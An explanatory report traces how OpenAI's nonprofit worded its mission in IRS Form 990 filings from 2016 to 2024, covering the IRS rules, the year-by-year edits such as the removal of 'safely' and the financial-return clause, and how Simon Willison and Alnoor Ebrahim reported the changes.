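# OpenAI's mission statements in its IRS Form 990 filings, 2016 to 2024

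## What Form 990 asks about a charity's mission

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still oversees the business. Like most US charities, this nonprofit files a public return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. The form includes a question about the filer's mission. OpenAI's answer went through six wordings between the returns for 2016 and 2024. The last is a single sentence that omits earlier references to safety and to freedom from any need for financial return. Commentators have read the edits as a record of changing aims. Whether that reading is justified depends partly on what the IRS asks filers to write, and on who writes the answer and when.

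The filer is a Delaware corporation that was called OpenAI Inc. until 28 October 2025 and has been the OpenAI Foundation since. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business, which it controlled, with a "capped-profit" structure. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit was entitled to any profit above that, according to the nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The nonprofit's own staff fell from 113 in 2018 to one in 2024. In October 2025 a recapitalization turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the nonprofit kept control and that its 2025 return, obtained by the *New York Times*, valued its shares and warrants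 at about $167 billion. Its total assets had been $14.7 million a year earlier. The nine returns for 2016 to 2024 all cover years before the recapitalization.

### Who files, and why anyone can read the result

Form 990 is an information return filed mostly by organisations exempt from income tax. It covers their income, spending, pay, governance and activities. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), an exempt organisation must file the full form if its gross receipts for the year reach $200,000 or its total assets reach $500,000 at the year's end. Smaller organisations can file a short form or, if they are very small, an electronic notice. Private foundations file Form 990-PF instead. OpenAI's nonprofit has "Foundation" in its new name, but it filed for 2024 as a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers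 charitable, scientific and educational organisations, among others.

OpenAI has sometimes met the asset test but not the receipts test. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit returns, lists revenue of $11,728 for 2021 and $44,485 for 2022, both far below $200,000. But the nonprofit held nearly $20 million in assets at the end of 2021 and $18.8 million at the end of 2022, so it still had to file a full return with the IRS, including the mission question.

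Section 6104 of the tax code makes the returns public. An organisation must let people inspect them and must either supply copies on request or post them online. The IRS also releases them, and ProPublica republishes them, including OpenAI's from 2016 to 2024. The main exception is donor information, much of which stays confidential. The IRS warns filers in its instructions that some people use the form as their main or only source on an organisation, so what a filer writes there can determine how they see it.

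Form 990 also asks whether a filer makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. For 2018, OpenAI answered that documents were available upon request, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a web page reproducing that return's data. For 2024, it answered that no documents were available "except as required by law". The law does require OpenAI to make the return itself available.

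### Four places where a filer describes itself

A charity's Form 990 has two answers that could be called its "mission statement," and two other parts of the form contain text that people easily confuse with them.

| Place on the form | What the IRS asks for | What OpenAI entered for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part I, line 1 | The mission or the most significant activities | One sentence on its mission |
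| Part III, line 1 | The mission | The same sentence |
| Part III, line 4a | Accomplishments of the largest program service, with its cost | A long paragraph on grants, research, safety work and products |
| Schedule O | Explanations, and any text that does not fit elsewhere | Notes on governance, including the change of name |

The IRS tells organisations to use the first line of Part I, the summary page, to describe either their mission or their most significant activities for the year, "whichever the organization wishes to highlight". The line could therefore change from one year to the next because the filer switched from describing its mission to describing its activities, even if the mission stayed the same.

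Part III, line 1 is stricter. There the IRS wants the mission as the organisation's mission statement gives it, or as the governing body has otherwise adopted it. The governing body here is the board of directors. If the board has never adopted or ratified a mission, the filer must write "None." So when OpenAI puts text on this line it is also telling the IRS, by implication, that its board has adopted or ratified a mission. (These instructions belong to the 2025 form, one year after the last of the nine returns. The questions printed on the 2024 form fit them.)

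That implication does not show that directors voted on the words in the box. The form's question begins "Briefly describe", which leaves room to shorten or paraphrase, and the line has no space for the date of a board resolution. If the text changes between two returns, the board may have adopted a new mission, or someone may have described the old one in other words. Determining which happened requires evidence beyond the return, such as minutes or a resolution.

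The Part I and Part III answers in OpenAI's 2024 return are identical, including a missing apostrophe. This is unsurprising, since the IRS advises filers to complete Part I late, using material from other parts of the form. This report therefore calls both answers the "mission line", although the stricter rule applies to Part III.

The accomplishments narrative in line 4a covers a particular year and should be new in each filing. Filers must describe their three largest program services by expenses, and the IRS asks for concrete measures such as the number of clients served or publications issued. For intangible output such as research, it asks for the activity's objective. For 2018 OpenAI listed the publication of its Charter (a statement of principles separate from the tax return), a robot hand that could manipulate objects, and software that beat a team of strong players at the video game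 Dota 2.

By 2024 the narrative included work that the spending reported beside it had not funded. OpenAI reported one program service, costing $7,672,066, of which $7,610,333 went out as grants. The paragraph describes some of that grant-making, then lists milestones that the nonprofit claimed "through its control" of the for-profit companies, including early work on the video model Sora and the free release of a reasoning model, o1-mini. None of the $7.7 million paid for those products. The nonprofit justified including them partly by stating that each related organisation "is legally bound to pursue the Organizations mission". If that is right, the mission and its wording matter well beyond a charity with one employee.

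Every filer must attach Schedule O, where it can continue answers that do not fit on the main form, so the space on the form does not limit an answer's length. OpenAI's Schedule O for 2024 covers only governance and adds nothing about the mission.

### What the IRS can do with the answer

An officer signs the return under penalties of perjury, and the IRS can fine an organisation whose return is late, incomplete or incorrect. At the rates in the 2025 instructions, the fine would be at most $13,000 for a charity with the $691,271 in gross receipts that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024. If a charity stops serving exempt purposes, the IRS can impose the heavier penalty of revoking its tax exemption, and the charity's own account of its mission could be evidence in such a case.

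In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the field has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to evaluate whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and deserves to keep its tax exemption. The IRS can use it this way, but the question Willison quotes is from Part I, where a filer may describe its activities instead of its mission, and what is known of IRS practice suggests that the text plays a modest role.

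The best evidence of how the IRS checks mission statements in practice is its *Governance Check Sheet* (2009), a form that agents fill in when they examine public charities. Under the companion *Governance Project Guide Sheet for Completing the Project Check Sheet* (2023 copy), agents record whether the organisation has a written mission statement that reflects its current 501(c)(3) purposes. They compare the statement with the purposes listed in the tax code, not with the previous year's wording, so a sentence about artificial intelligence benefiting humanity would probably satisfy an agent with or without the word "safely".

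Accounts of the check sheet's purpose differ. *IRS Issues Check Sheet for Tax-Exempt Organizations' Governance Practices*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described it as a tool for finding out in an audit how far a charity's governance conforms to IRS guidelines. The accounting firm GBQ (2013) wrote that the IRS used it "strictly for research purposes". GBQ also relayed an early finding from Lois Lerner, then head of the IRS division for exempt organisations, that charities with a written mission statement were more likely to comply with tax law. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns whether a charity has a mission statement. Neither firm mentions a charity that got into trouble for rewording its mission statement.

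### Who writes, approves and signs

The 2018 and 2024 returns both list Fontanello Duffield & Otake, a San Francisco accounting firm, as the paid preparer. The IRS holds the organisation responsible for its return even when a paid preparer completes it. Neither return identifies who drafted the mission line.

OpenAI described how it reviews the form. For 2018, according to return data at Siviq, the controller and the chief operating officer (COO) first reviewed it with the preparer, and the COO then presented it to the board's finance committee for approval. Chris Clark, the COO and secretary, signed it. For 2024, the audit committee, made up only of independent directors, reviewed and approved the return, and all the directors received it before filing. Sam Altman signed it as director, president and chief executive. The board then had nine voting members, eight of them independent.

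These descriptions of the procedure come from OpenAI itself, and a committee approving a return of several dozen pages may spend its time on pay and related companies. Still, the procedure makes it unlikely that an accountant wrote the mission line without the board's knowledge. Directors received the sentence twice in 2025, though the procedure doesn't show whether they noticed the change or what they thought of it.

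### The year on the return and the date of the signature

A return is named for the year it covers, and OpenAI's tax year is the calendar year, so the 2018 return covers January to December 2018. It was due on 15 May 2019, but filers can get an automatic six-month extension, which moves the deadline to 15 November. Clark signed it on 15 November 2019, the last day allowed with an extension. Altman signed the 2024 return on Monday, 17 November 2025, which was also the last day allowed, because the 15th was a Saturday and the IRS accepts the next business day.

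Clark signed the 2018 return ten and a half months after the year ended. By then OpenAI's capped-profit business, created in March 2019, was already operating. The mission statement on a return may therefore reflect events after the year printed on it.

The IRS tells filers to give information for the tax year unless an instruction specifies otherwise, and the instruction for the mission question does not. The 2018 return should therefore give the mission as it stood in 2018. But the filer completes the return the following autumn and may copy the mission from the website as it reads then. The form has no check on which version they use.

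Some parts of the form explicitly call for information from after the end of the tax year. The filer's web address and principal officer must be current on the day of filing. Filers must also report significant changes to their governing documents since they filed their previous return, which is why OpenAI's 2024 return reports a change of name from October 2025. The same return gives the new name at the top, followed by "fka OpenAI Inc", although nobody used the new name in 2024.

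A new mission statement must have been written by the day an officer signed the return, but the return doesn't establish how much earlier. An officer signed the 2024 return, which gives the mission in a single sentence, on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The board could have settled on that sentence that month or long before.

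## The mission text in each return from 2016 to 2024

OpenAI's nine returns contain six wordings of the mission line. The longest has 88 words and the latest has 13.

| Tax year | Signing date | Change from the year before | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 December 2017 | First wording, in three sentences | 88 |
| 2017 | Unconfirmed | None | 88 |
| 2018 | 15 November 2019 | Loses the sentence on community and open sharing | 64 |
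| 2019 | Unconfirmed | None | 64 |
| 2020 | 15 November 2021 | Loses "as a whole"; "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes" | 60 |
| 2021 | Submitted 15 November 2022 | New text almost throughout; "digital intelligence" becomes "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | 62 |
| 2022 | Extended deadline 15 November 2023 | Gains "safely" | 63 |
| 2023 | 13 November 2024 | None | 63 |
| 2024 | 17 November 2025 | A single sentence on artificial general intelligence | 13 |

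Chris Clark signed the returns for 2016, 2018 and 2020, and Sam Altman signed those for 2023 and 2024. For 2021, the table gives the date OpenAI submitted its Form 990, which an officer may have signed earlier. The public copy of the 2022 return shows a deadline extension but no date beside Clark's name.

### Do the two answers agree?

In the returns for 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024, OpenAI gave the same answer, word for word, in Part I and Part III. Part I lets an organization describe its mission or its activities, but Part III allows only the mission, so a switch from one to the other can't explain OpenAI's edits. For 2022, OpenAI wrote "See Schedule O" on both lines and put the text in that schedule twice, once under each question.

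The IRS releases electronic returns as data, with a separate field for each answer. Sites that republish the data sometimes put the wrong text at the top of the page. Siviq heads its pages on the 2016 and 2020 returns with the shorter text that OpenAI first used for 2018. The raw fields further down both pages have the right wording. Someone who read only the top of each page would conclude that the openness sentence had never existed and that nothing changed in 2020.

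There is less evidence for 2017, 2019 and 2021. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2017 opens with the same words as the 2016 return, and Willison, who went through all nine returns, reported no edit that year. He also reported none for 2019, and the table's 2019 row is based on his comparison. For 2021, the charity-data site Intellispect reproduces the Part III answer, which begins with the new mission to build general-purpose AI and doesn't include the word "safely". The rest of the 2021 wording is consistent with Willison's account.

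Several of the texts are missing apostrophes, as in "OpenAIs" and "Were trying", probably because the filing software drops curly apostrophes and keeps straight ones. In the 2016 data, "AI's" keeps its apostrophe but "OpenAI's" loses it. The public copy of the 2022 return, which looks like the preparer's own version, has a curly apostrophe in "OpenAI's". The errors, which Willison and others have reproduced, are not evidence of how carefully anyone drafted the text.

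### The 2016 wording and where it came from

In its 2016 return, OpenAI said its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" and to choose whichever course was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It would do this "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It predicted that AI would help shape the 21st century, and said it wanted to help the world build safe AI and to see the benefits spread widely and evenly. The text ended with a sentence about community and openness.

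OpenAI had already published most of this text. Its launch announcement of 11 December 2015 contains the opening sentence, with "Our goal" instead of "OpenAI's goal". The sentence about openness comes from a June 2016 blog post on OpenAI's technical goals, which also paired safe AI with wide and even distribution.

OpenAI's registration with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, described its goal in words close to those of the 2016 return, and it was submitted well before OpenAI filed a Form 990. A charity that holds assets in California must register within thirty days of first receiving any, and OpenAI gave the date it first received them as 7 January 2016.

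Clark signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2017) for tax year 2016 on 11 December 2017, almost four weeks after the usual extended deadline. The stated review procedure was much the same as for 2018. The directors in 2016 included Altman and Elon Musk.

If OpenAI copied its first mission line from its own publicity, a change in a later return may only show that someone copied a newer page. Copying would also explain the informal tone, since a lawyer drafting a statement of purpose would probably not have begun a sentence with "We're trying".

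### The openness sentence

The last 24 words of the 2016 text are missing from the 2018 return. In them, OpenAI said it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

This was a looser promise than the name "OpenAI" might suggest. OpenAI wrote that it was "trying" and that it "wanted" to share, so the sentence expresses an intention, not a duty. It mentions sharing plans and capabilities, but not code, data or trained models. Sharing "capabilities" could mean telling people what the systems can do or handing over the systems. "Along the way" is the most demanding part, since it implies sharing during the work and not only at the end. OpenAI had been more specific in its launch announcement, where it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

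OpenAI's activities in 2016 fitted its stated mission. In that year's accomplishments narrative, it listed the beta release of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for testing software that learns by trial and reward, along with nearly half a dozen research papers and a self-organised machine learning conference.

The 2018 return has the first two sentences of the old text unchanged and nothing after them. Whoever made the edit removed one whole sentence and left the other 64 words alone. Clark signed that return on 15 November 2019, and several things had happened by then:

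- In April 2018 OpenAI had published its Charter, in which it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.
- In February 2019 it had announced a language model, GPT-2, and held back the full version because of possible misuse. It released that version on 5 November 2019, ten days before Clark signed.
- In March 2019 it had created the capped-profit subsidiary.

Musk had also left the board. The Siviq data for 2018 has "Resigned 22118" beside his name, presumably meaning 21 February 2018.

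The timing of the 2017 return makes it less likely that the Charter led to the deletion, although OpenAI listed the Charter among the year's achievements in the same return that dropped the openness sentence. The 2017 return was due on 15 May 2018, five weeks after OpenAI published the Charter. If OpenAI took its usual extension, an officer signed the return that autumn, so the sentence was still in a return signed months after the Charter and disappeared from the next one. The largest event between the two signings was the creation of the capped-profit subsidiary.

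That is only weak evidence for a commercial motive. Someone may have copied the 2016 text into the 2017 return without reading it, and first read it closely in 2019. The date of the 2017 signature is also unconfirmed. It is more certain that OpenAI removed the sentence from its tax return after it had publicly qualified the promise and recently acted against it.

OpenAI continued to report open work. For 2020, it cited Microscope, a collection of images of the insides of neural networks, meant to help other researchers, and a scholarship programme in which each participant completed an open-source project. For 2022, it listed Whisper, an open-source speech recogniser, and a programme giving outside researchers early access to its models.

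The narratives do become less informative about the main models, though. In the 2020 return, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. In the 2023 return, it listed the *GPT-4 Technical Report* as an achievement but didn't give the model's size, which it had also declined to disclose in the report itself. Withholding the size is a clearer sign of reduced openness than deleting the sentence, and it came more than three years later.

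### A small edit in 2020

In the 2020 return, "benefit humanity as a whole" becomes "benefit humanity", and "We think" becomes "OpenAI believes". A second "we" in the "OpenAI believes" sentence is also gone, but the verb after it is still "want" ("and want to help the world"), evidently because someone didn't finish changing the first person to the third.

The removal of "as a whole" looks like tidying. The phrase had never been precise, the other edits to the sentence mostly fixed pronouns, and the clauses on safe AI, distribution and financial return all stayed. The cut does make the wording vaguer, since a benefit to "humanity as a whole" is naturally read as a total, which may be positive even if some people lose.

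In the accomplishments narrative of the same return, OpenAI described its mission as "the development of Artificial General Intelligence that benefits humanity". The return, which Clark signed on 15 November 2021, therefore contained two descriptions of the mission. The mission line referred to advancing digital intelligence, while the narrative referred to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had defined in its Charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Like the single sentence that replaced the mission line four returns later, the narrative's version has no reference to safety or financial return.

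### The rewrite of 2021

OpenAI rewrote most of the text for 2021, although the length barely changed. It kept the clause on financial return and the words about wide and even distribution. Elsewhere:

| 2020 return | 2021 return |
|---|---|
| A "goal" to "advance digital intelligence" | A "mission" to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" |
| In the way "most likely to benefit humanity" | AI "that benefits humanity" |
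| AI "will help shape the 21st century" | AI could have "a profound, positive impact on the world" |
| OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | The company's goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |

The last of these altered the role OpenAI claimed for itself. Up to 2020 it described itself as one participant helping the world build the technology, but from 2021 it said it would build the technology itself and put it into use. gu-log's *Simon Willison Dug Up OpenAI's Tax Returns* (2026) also dates the phrase "the company's goal" to 2021. This blog post retells Willison's findings, so it is not independent confirmation, but the Part III text at Intellispect also contains the phrase.

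The new wording matched what OpenAI was doing. In 2020 it opened a private test of its API, which lets developers build its models into their own apps, and it reviewed each app before launch. When it submitted the 2021 return on 15 November 2022, it had been deploying AI commercially for about two years and was fifteen days from releasing ChatGPT.

The text fits OpenAI as a whole, including the businesses the nonprofit controlled, much better than it fits the nonprofit that filed it. OpenAI Inc. had 52 employees in 2016 and 113 in 2018, when it ran the research itself. After the research moved to the capped-profit subsidiary, the number fell to 11 in 2020 and 6 in 2021. Its expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $1.4 million in 2021, according to ProPublica. The nonprofit therefore began to describe its mission as building AI when its subsidiary was doing that work. "The company's goal"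 is also an odd phrase for a charity to use about itself.

The newer sentence also drops "most likely." Under the older wording, the benefit was uncertain and OpenAI committed to choosing the course with the best chance of producing it. The newer wording includes the benefit in its description of the product. Read strictly, the older version is a more useful standard because one can ask whether a particular decision was the most beneficial one available, though an outsider would struggle to test either version.

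Fontanello Duffield & Otake prepared every OpenAI *Form 990* whose preparer is known. The individual preparer changed between the 2020 and 2022 returns, the same period in which the mission text was rewritten. Nothing connects the two events, and the new text reads like the work of someone inside OpenAI. The same person prepared the returns from 2022 to 2024, so a change of preparer does not explain the much larger cut in the 2024 return.

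### "Safely" arrives in 2022 and stays for 2023

The 2022 text makes three changes to the 2021 text. It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity", puts the abbreviation "AI" in brackets after its full form, and replaces "the company's goal" with "our goal". Only the first change affects the substance. The text already contained "safe AI technology", so OpenAI mentioned safety twice in each of two returns.

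The review procedure had also changed. For 2020, OpenAI reported that the chief operating officer would present the form to the board, but did not mention approval. For 2022, it reported that the whole board, which had nine voting members, "reviews and approves the full Form 990". The 2022 wording was therefore the first that the full board, rather than a committee, claimed to have approved.

On 17 November 2023, two days after the extended deadline for that return, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. OpenAI reported three voting members for 2023, of whom only Adam D'Angelo had been on the board of nine.

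The mission text in the 2023 return, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024, is the same as the year before, including "safely" and the clause on financial return, even though the signer and nearly the whole board had changed. Someone may have weighed the old text and chosen to keep it, or may have just carried it forward, so the lack of change is poor evidence that anyone reaffirmed it.

### "As widely and evenly distributed as possible"

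This phrase lasted longer than most, appearing in the first eight returns but not the ninth. However, what OpenAI proposed to distribute changed over time.

In its 2015 launch announcement, OpenAI said that AI itself should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The 2016 return referred instead to distributing "AI's benefits", which a company could do while keeping its models to itself. In the 2021 return, the phrase became "its benefits", where "its" refers to the safe AI technology that the company would develop and deploy. Read literally, this narrowed the promise again, from the benefits of AI in general to the benefits of OpenAI's own products. Whoever edited the sentence may not have noticed, since the change follows from the new grammar.

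The 2024 sentence replaces all this with a benefit to "all of humanity". That covers "widely" quite well, perhaps better than the original did, because it includes everyone, but it does not cover "evenly". AGI could make everyone slightly better off and a few thousand people enormously rich, and still benefit all of humanity. Under the older wording, OpenAI would at least have had to explain why a more equal outcome was not possible.

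It is hard to tell how much the phrase affected OpenAI's conduct, but the nonprofit's grants give a rough indication. In 2020 it paid out $10.25 million in grants, of which $10 million went to an Oakland charity called UBI Charitable, according to Siviq. UBI stands for universal basic income, which is a direct attempt at even distribution. In later returns OpenAI mentioned sponsoring "a comprehensive basic income study", presumably with this money. But the nonprofit's grants fell to $75,000 in 2021, when the phrase was still in place, and came to $7.6 million in 2024, the first year without it.

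A weaker form of the idea remains in the 2024 narrative, where OpenAI cited a commitment to make the benefit of AI "widely available and broadly beneficial", with free access to the o1-mini model as its example. The word "evenly" no longer appears in the narrative either.

### The single sentence of 2024

In its 2024 return, OpenAI stated its mission in 13 words: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

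The mission statement in the 2024 return is 50 words shorter than the one in the 2023 return, by far the largest cut in the series. The 2018 edit removed 24 words, and the other edits changed the length by four words at most. The 2024 edit removed both references to safety, the clause on financial return, the statement of belief about AI's impact, the commitment to deploy the technology responsibly and the promise to distribute its benefits widely and evenly.

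Altman signed the last return with the long text on 13 November 2024 and the first with the short text on 17 November 2025, so the wording on the return changed in the 369 days between those signatures. The label "the 2024 mission statement" could mislead, because it suggests an edit during 2024, and Altman was still signing the old wording that November. OpenAI had used almost the same words as the short text in its Charter long before either return.

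This is the first return with the term AGI in its mission line, though the 2020 narrative had already used it. The mission line's wording changed from "digital intelligence" (2016 to 2020) to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" (2021 to 2023) to "artificial general intelligence" (2024). Taken at face value, the aim became more specific. Digital intelligence could include almost any clever software, a general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, and AGI, by OpenAI's own definition, must outperform people at most paid work.

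The drafters probably did not see "digital intelligence", "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and AGI as three separate aims, because they mixed these terms within single returns. In 2020 the mission line used "digital intelligence" while the narrative used AGI. In 2024 the mission line used AGI, while the narrative ended with a hope for "safe, effective, and productive general-purpose artificial intelligence", as it had in 2022 and 2023. The mission line's switch to AGI probably reflects a decision to use OpenAI's standard sentence, and is little evidence of what the company was trying to make.

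The change of verb may matter more. OpenAI's mission was first to "advance" digital intelligence, then to "build" general-purpose AI, and is now to "ensure" that AGI benefits people. One can ensure a good outcome without building anything, for instance by overseeing a company or making grants, so "ensure" suits a nonprofit with one employee better than "build" did. The new mission is also harder to achieve, since OpenAI cannot ensure that AGI benefits everyone if someone else develops it badly.

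### Six versions and five changes

The nine returns contain at least six wordings of the mission. Six of the returns can be compared in full on both mission lines: 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 and 2023 texts are identical, so these six returns have five wordings. The 2021 text is a sixth, because it already has "general-purpose artificial intelligence" but doesn't yet have "safely". The evidence is thinnest for 2017 and 2019, but a different wording in either year could only raise the count.

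Six versions in sequence make five changes, and the table shows what each version contains.

| | 2016–17 | 2018–19 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022–23 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Digital intelligence | Digital intelligence | Digital intelligence | General-purpose AI | General-purpose AI | AGI |
| Who benefits | Humanity as a whole | Humanity as a whole | Humanity | Humanity | Humanity | All of humanity |
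| Open sharing | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wide and even benefits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Safe" or "safely" | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Both | Neither |
| Free of need for financial return | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Counting versions gives every edit the same weight, but some edits matter more than others. The 2020 edit only changed pronouns and dropped three words. The edits that changed OpenAI's commitments are probably the deletions in 2018 and 2024, the addition in 2022, and the 2021 rewrite, which changed OpenAI's role from helping to build AI to building it itself.

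The table also shows that OpenAI removed commitments from its mission text in two returns, those for 2018 and 2024, and that most of the removals came in 2024. In the years between, it added a commitment on safety and removed none, apart from the possible narrowing of "its benefits".

### The return for 2025

The 2025 return covers the year of the recapitalization. In January 2026, ProPublica's list of returns still ended with 2024. The *New York Times* has since obtained the 2025 return, according to the IT之家 report on the nonprofit's assets, but the wording of its mission statement is unconfirmed. The 2024 wording is therefore the latest known, and it is not known whether the 2025 return has a seventh version.

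## How the edits were compiled and reported

The edits to OpenAI's mission statement became news over about ten days in February 2026. By then the oldest had been on record for more than six years, since November 2019, when Clark signed a return that omitted the sentence about openness. Anyone could download the returns, but finding the edits meant opening them one by one and comparing a few lines of text in each.

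### Public copies of the returns

Charity Navigator, a site that rates US charities, gives OpenAI's nonprofit 0% for disclosure of its tax form. That probably means the nonprofit does not post its returns on its own website.

Most readers therefore go to ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. Its page on OpenAI lists revenue, expenses, assets and officers' pay for each year from 2016, and links to the returns. The mission text appears only in the returns. ProPublica and Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts government records online, had to obtain and process documents from before 2017. The IRS has since offered returns for bulk download, and all of OpenAI's returns date from this later period, as the first was signed in December 2017. ProPublica warns that its pages may not reflect amended returns, so any comparison based on them may miss amendments.

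Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with a large online archive of documents about AI, keeps copies of several OpenAI returns, including those for 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022 and the version of the 2020 return that OpenAI filed in California. The 2017 and 2020 copies were online by May 2024.

Branwen's copies also fill gaps in the evidence for the early wordings. Part III of OpenAI's *Form 990 (2019)* has the 2018 text word for word, which confirms that OpenAI made no edit in 2019. In OpenAI's *Form 990 (2017)*, the words on wide and even distribution are followed by "Were try", the beginning of the openness sentence, so that sentence was still there in 2017.

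There is no known year-by-year comparison from before February 2026. Someone may have made one privately or in a forum, but Branwen seems to have collected the documents without comparing the mission lines. Journalists also had little to write about in the early edits. Until November 2025, every return had a paragraph that mentioned safe AI and freedom from a need for financial return, and readers would have had to compare two returns side by side to notice that a few words had changed. The 2024 return was the first in which the change was obvious at a glance.

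### Willison's version history

Willison compared the texts with Git, a program that software developers use to keep successive versions of a file. Git can mark exactly which words differ between two versions. In his post of 13 February 2026 he described the procedure, which had four steps:

1. He went through the returns on ProPublica's site and extracted the mission text for each year from 2016 to 2024.
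2. With the help of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, he turned the texts into the history of a single file.
3. Git puts a date on each saved version, or "commit". Left alone, it would have dated them all to February 2026, so he had Claude Code fake the dates, presumably to match the years of the returns.
4. He published the result as a Gist, a small shared file on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its revisions page displays each edit with the deleted and added words marked.

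This method works well for finding small edits. A person reading the 2018 and 2020 texts could easily miss the loss of "as a whole", but a program compares every word. The comparison also shows which years OpenAI changed nothing, because identical texts produce no marked words.

The results depend on accurate copying. Software that read only the mission fields would have missed the 2022 text, which is in Schedule O, but Willison found it. The edits he described match the returns, except that he counted the deleted sentence about openness as two in his description of the 2018 image.

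The fake dates could mislead people more. Willison was open about them, but someone who finds the Gist without reading his post might think OpenAI changed its mission on those dates. The returns don't give the actual dates of the changes either.

Willison called it "really interesting" to see what OpenAI had changed, and he remarked that the company sounded more confident in 2021, when "most likely to benefit" became "benefits". He also kept up a running joke about money, pointing out after the 2020, 2021 and 2022 edits that OpenAI was still unconstrained by a need for financial return. When the financial-return wording disappeared in 2024, he guessed that OpenAI could "finally start focusing on that need to generate financial returns". He noted that the new sentence didn't mention safety, and he didn't try to explain the rewrite.

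In a separate note, Willison (2026) looked for an equivalent at Anthropic, which is not a nonprofit and does not file Form 990. He found its Delaware incorporation documents "much less interesting", with one change since 2021, to a sentence about the company's public benefit.

### Ebrahim and the missing word

Willison's closing point was about money. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School who studies nonprofit accountability, made the word "safely" the focus of the story in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The hackers.pub post *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* links to the article under its original headline, which went on to call OpenAI's new structure "a test for whether AI serves society or shareholders".

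Ebrahim noticed the change while reviewing OpenAI's latest return, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, the copy of his article on his school's website. He published OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 returns with the article and reproduced the mission lines as images from Candid, another database of charity filings. Both returns have annotations in his name, probably left by highlighting the text.

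Two consecutive returns are enough to show that OpenAI dropped the word "safely", but not how long it had been there. Ebrahim quoted the 2022 wording as what OpenAI "used to say" and did not mention that "safely" was new that year. His readers could easily have concluded that the word dated from OpenAI's founding.

He drew a much stronger conclusion than Willison did. In his view, the loss of "safely" and of the clause on financial return "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks its profits above the safety of its products. "Explicitly" is hard to defend, because OpenAI made no statement about priorities in the return and Ebrahim was inferring one from an omission. He did offer some context:

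- The new wording coincided with the restructuring.
- The news site Platformer had reported that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team.
- OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the safety of its products, some of them alleging wrongful death and assisted suicide.

He also acknowledged that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission on its website. The lawsuits made the missing word newsworthy, as he said, but they aren't evidence of why OpenAI changed the sentence.

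Ebrahim wrote that the change had "largely gone unreported – outside highly specialized outlets", so he apparently knew of earlier reports, but he didn't name them.

### The new structure as a test

Most of Ebrahim's article is about the restructuring, which he introduces through the word "safely". He traced the pressure to restructure to a funding round in late 2024, when investors put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with no cap on profits. After the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit held 26% of the business and Microsoft held 27%. Ebrahim thought this made OpenAI a test of how society oversees organisations that could do both enormous good and catastrophic harm.

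His article lists three safeguards in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. A safety committee on the nonprofit's board has powers that could extend to halting a product's release. The for-profit board must consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The nonprofit's board appoints every director of the for-profit company. He doubted that these safeguards would work because all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would be overseeing themselves. He also argued that it is hard to hold the directors accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission explicitly refers to it.

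The second reason gives the wording of the mission some practical importance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In its view, the most important was the duty to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. It gave that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Directors who must decide a safety question based on one sentence would get more guidance if that sentence included "safely". But a rule that excludes profit from the decision is a stronger protection than the word "safely" on a tax form, provided someone enforces the rule.

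Ebrahim's claim that the nonprofit's board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control is weaker. He based that figure on the nonprofit's 26% shareholding, but his own list includes its power to appoint the whole for-profit board. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control". He chairs the board and has an interest in describing it that way, but the power of appointment supports him. The overlap between the boards is a stronger objection than the shareholding, since it applies however many shares the nonprofit owns.

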